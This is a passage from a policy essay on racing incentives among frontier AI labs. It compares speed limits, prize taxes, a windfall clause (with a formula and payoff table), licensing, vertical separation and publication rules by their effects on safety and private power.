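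Companies can also sincerely want a common rule, as Bueno de Mesquita points out in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Outsiders can't easily tell these motives apart, so the terms of the law are a better guide. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points.

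In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports both terms but doubts the audits would be effective. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and another that it actually follows. He also says labs haven't given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, because the labs want to protect their intellectual property. A law could require that access, but it would also have to protect trade secrets.

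An American law would not bind Chinese developers, but Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. Chinese companies would have less advanced algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distil, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. This argument weakens as Chinese labs catch up and have less to copy, which is one reason Lifland and colleagues want an international agreement as early as possible.

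They also warn that officials could abuse or mismanage a risk cap, because estimates of risk are subjective. Shares of computing power are a cruder measure, but they give officials less room to punish a company they dislike. That matters to anyone who fears unaccountable private power, since a government that is also unaccountable would be a poor replacement.

Others think a speed limit is too weak. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. According to Jonathan Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, Congress had not passed any of the bipartisan proposals for mandatory audits, tests before deployment or shutdown powers as of late November.

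### A smaller prize for winning

A government could also reduce what a developer gains by coming first. It could cap the price of the winner's model, make the winner sell access on equal terms, or take some of the profit. Narechania and Sitaraman support price regulation and open access as ways to help competition and reduce inequality. The idea that these tools could also slow a race is an inference from Gan's result that labs hurry less when the prize is smaller.

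A policy's effect depends on which layer of the AI industry it targets. Capping the price of AI models would reduce the winner's profit, while capping the price of cloud computing would make racing cheaper without reducing that profit. An access rule for models would stop the winner from using its lead to take over the market for applications, but access to a leading model may also help newcomers build competing models.

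The effect of a tax also depends on who gets the money. Suppose there are three labs, each worth $200 billion if it survives, and the winner gains another $600 billion. In Gan's model, taxing away $400 billion of that gain would lower each lab's hurdle for a month of delay from 8.25 to 4.5 per cent. Dividing the $400 billion equally among the three labs would lower it further, to 3.25 per cent, because a losing lab would receive more money.

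Antimonopoly scholars would strongly object to the second version because it leaves all the money with the labs. The industry already has a mild form of it, since Alphabet owns DeepMind but also gains if Anthropic wins. Such cross-ownership may ease the race a little while further concentrating wealth and influence. A tax that paid for public services would slow the labs slightly less but spread the gains much more widely.

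Investors would object that reducing the potential rewards discourages research. People who want slower frontier development may welcome that effect, but it could also reduce spending on useful medical or scientific models. A tax on only the very largest profits would do less damage, but it would also do less to slow a company that doubted it would ever earn them. American rules also would not reduce the potential rewards for a Chinese developer.

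A smaller prize can also make voluntary restraint less effective. With three labs and a prize of $200 billion, Gan's formula implies that if one lab slowed down slightly, the other two would speed up slightly. The policy would therefore work better with a binding speed limit than with a campaign for one careful lab to set an example.

### What a windfall clause changes

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which companies would shrink the prize themselves by promising in advance to donate a large share of any extremely high profits from AI to good causes. The original aim was to share the benefits more fairly. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the promise to the Armstrong race to see whether it would also make developers more careful.

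Without the clause, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, its lead divided by the companies' enmity. With the clause, the leader can afford:

s = Δ / (e × k), where k = (1 − τ) / (1 − τ + τv)

Here τ is the share of the prize that the winner donates, and v is how much a company cares about a donated dollar compared with a dollar it keeps, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (just as much). Bova and colleagues instead use "donation enmity", which is 1 − v. The good causes receive the donation whichever company wins, so a company that cares about them has less reason to insist on winning. The follower then puts less pressure on the leader, so the leader can be more careful.

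The table applies the formula to a race with a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 1. The leader's expected payoff includes the value it places on its donations.

| Share donated | Value of a donated dollar to the company | Chance of disaster | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 0.10 |
| 80% | 75 cents | 60% | 0.32 |
| 92.3% | 75 cents | 0 | 0.77 |
| 80% | 20 cents | 82% | 0.06 |
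| 80% | Nothing | 90% | 0.02 |

A company that cares a lot about the causes does better by donating almost the whole prize, because a safe prize that it mostly gives away is worth more to it than a 10 per cent chance of keeping everything. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous. In one of their typical races, with two companies, donating the whole prize pays off if the company values a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more. With five companies, their formula gives a threshold of about 33 cents.

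They also ask whether companies would want to quit once it was clear who was ahead. The leader would often like to weaken the clause, but would usually prefer the original to having no clause.

The bottom row of the table shows how the clause can fail. If companies care only about their own profit, the donation shrinks what the winner and the loser get from the prize by the same proportion, and they race as before. A smaller prize does slow the race in Gan's model because each losing lab keeps a valuable business that the tax doesn't touch. Anthropic and OpenAI might value donations because of their missions, but shareholders who invested for profit might not.

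All the competitors also have to join. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only when everyone has signed, so that nobody gives up money alone, but a single Chinese developer could then block it by not signing. Finally, the winner has to keep its promise, and a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

OpenAI has already abandoned a similar arrangement. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, before any investor had come close to reaching it.

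Even a clause that worked would share the money but not control of the technology. The winner would still decide who could use its model, and would gain more influence if it also chose which causes to fund. A tax set by law would solve part of this problem, because elected officials would decide how to spend the money and a company couldn't avoid paying by refusing to sign.

### Few labs, separate suppliers and equal customers

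The two camps worry about different layers of the industry, so a government could regulate each layer differently. It could license a few frontier developers and supervise them closely, bar cloud and application companies from owning them, and require the developers to sell access to all businesses on equal terms. This package is an inference from several proposals. Vipra and Korinek suggest licences for developers of the most advanced models, and Narechania and Sitaraman argue for separation and open access. The AI Impacts essay on integration also opposes vertical integration on safety grounds when a technology could be catastrophic.

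Supervisors would have only a few labs to inspect. A winning lab would have no medical or legal software of its own to favour, which would also make winning less valuable. A hospital that bought the winner's model would get the same terms as every other buyer.

It is hard to decide how few developers to allow. A single lab would have nobody to race, but officials would have no other lab to compare it with. Three labs would allow those comparisons, but in Gan's model, three labs race to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If three were allowed, the licence would therefore need to include a speed limit.

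An antimonopoly scholar could object that the government would be creating a protected oligopoly. The licences would be valuable, and their owners would lobby to keep newcomers out. Price regulation could limit the profits, and a company with a valuable licence would have more to lose by being careless, as Keeley found with banks. But the threat of losing the licence has to be credible. With three labs, a government could revoke one licence and let customers move to the other two, whereas a government that depended on one lab might never dare to revoke its licence.

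Officials could also license any developer that passed the tests instead of fixing the number of licenses. This would be fairer to newcomers and give incumbents less to protect, but the number of frontier developers might not stay small. A government would have to choose between guaranteeing open entry and limiting the number of competitors.

An equal-access rule needs a safety exception, which developers could use as an excuse to cut off a competitor. To limit this, the rule could allow refusals only on published grounds and let customers appeal to a regulator. OpenAI then could not have ended Cursor's access just because SpaceX had bought the company.

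### Publishing everything, or only some of it

If labs published what they learned, smaller companies could use it and the leaders would have fewer secrets. Antimonopoly scholars would have reason to like this, but its effect on racing is disputed. Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could tighten competition around the time advanced AI arrives. A developer that used any safety method that slowed it down or limited its system might then be unable to win. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods and goals.

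This is consistent with Gan's finding that complete and immediate publication would remove the incentive to race, if the two arguments describe different amounts of openness. Bostrom describes developers who can learn from one another but still win by taking the last step in private, which the full publication Gan describes would prevent. Partial openness could therefore be worse than secrecy or full publication, because it would shrink the leader's safety margin without removing the reward for coming first.

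Letting labs delay publication brings back part of the race, because a lab that can keep its findings to itself for six months could gain a six-month head start. In Gan's model, that would raise its chance of beating two otherwise equal competitors from 33 to 44 per cent, and a year's head start would raise it to 55 per cent. Labs could also go on doing secret research, and they would be most tempted to hide their most valuable findings.

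Foreign developers could read the publications too, so Chinese labs, which are months behind, would get the American labs' newest methods at once. Lifland and colleagues see an advantage in slowing American labs because Chinese companies would have less to copy, but full publication would give them more. It would slow an international race only if Chinese labs published everything as well.

Misuse, which Gan's model leaves out, is harder to fix because a method that makes models better at biology could help a drug company or someone building a weapon.

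Publication would also spread power less than it seems. If everyone knew the same methods, the company with the most chips could still run the most copies of a model and serve the most customers. Some of the labs' power would pass to the companies that own the data centres, which are already more concentrated than the labs.

A narrower rule, proposed by Lifland and colleagues, avoids some of these problems. Developers would have to publish the code and results from their required safety work, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project was really about safety, because a lab that disguised capability research as safety research would be giving it to its competitors. The exceptions would need care, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it. This rule is close to the kind of openness Bostrom favoured, and the case for it is the strongest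 of any form of sharing considered here.

### How the main measures compare

The table considers six measures separately and omits publicly owned AI and caps on training compute. "Breakup" means splitting one lab into two, and "separation" means taking labs away from cloud companies. The "prize" is what the winner gains over the losers. The entry on private power for pacing agreements assumes that companies could legally make such agreements, which is doubtful. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* also lists legal risks involving trade secrets and directors' duties to shareholders.

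None of the six policies does well in every column. A binding speed limit and separation would complement each other best, because one slows the labs and the other limits what their owners control.

| Measure | Number of racers | Size of prize | Ease of oversight | Private power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | One fewer, because two labs become one | Probably larger, because the winner has fewer competitors for customers | Mixed: fewer labs to inspect, but fewer to compare | More, because customers and governments have fewer alternatives |
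| Breakup | One more, if both halves survive | Little change, because either half could still win the market | Mixed: more labs to inspect, but more to compare | Less, because control passes to two companies |
| Separation | The same, or one fewer if a lab can't survive alone | Smaller, because the winner can't combine its lead with a cloud business | Easier, because a cloud company no longer polices its own lab | Less, because no company controls both layers |
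| Utility rules | The same at first, perhaps more later as access gets cheaper | Smaller if they cap model prices, unchanged if they cap only cloud prices | Harder, because regulators must keep checking prices and service | Less over customers, although the owners stay the same |
| Pacing agreement | The same, because every lab stays in business | The same, because the winner keeps its profits | Hard, because labs can cheat in secret unless outsiders check | More, because competitors jointly decide the pace |
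| Binding speed limit | The same, because the law slows labs without closing them | The same, although speed does less to win it | Mixed: limits on computing power are simple, but inspectors need access inside the labs | Slightly less, because officials set the pace but companies keep their customers |
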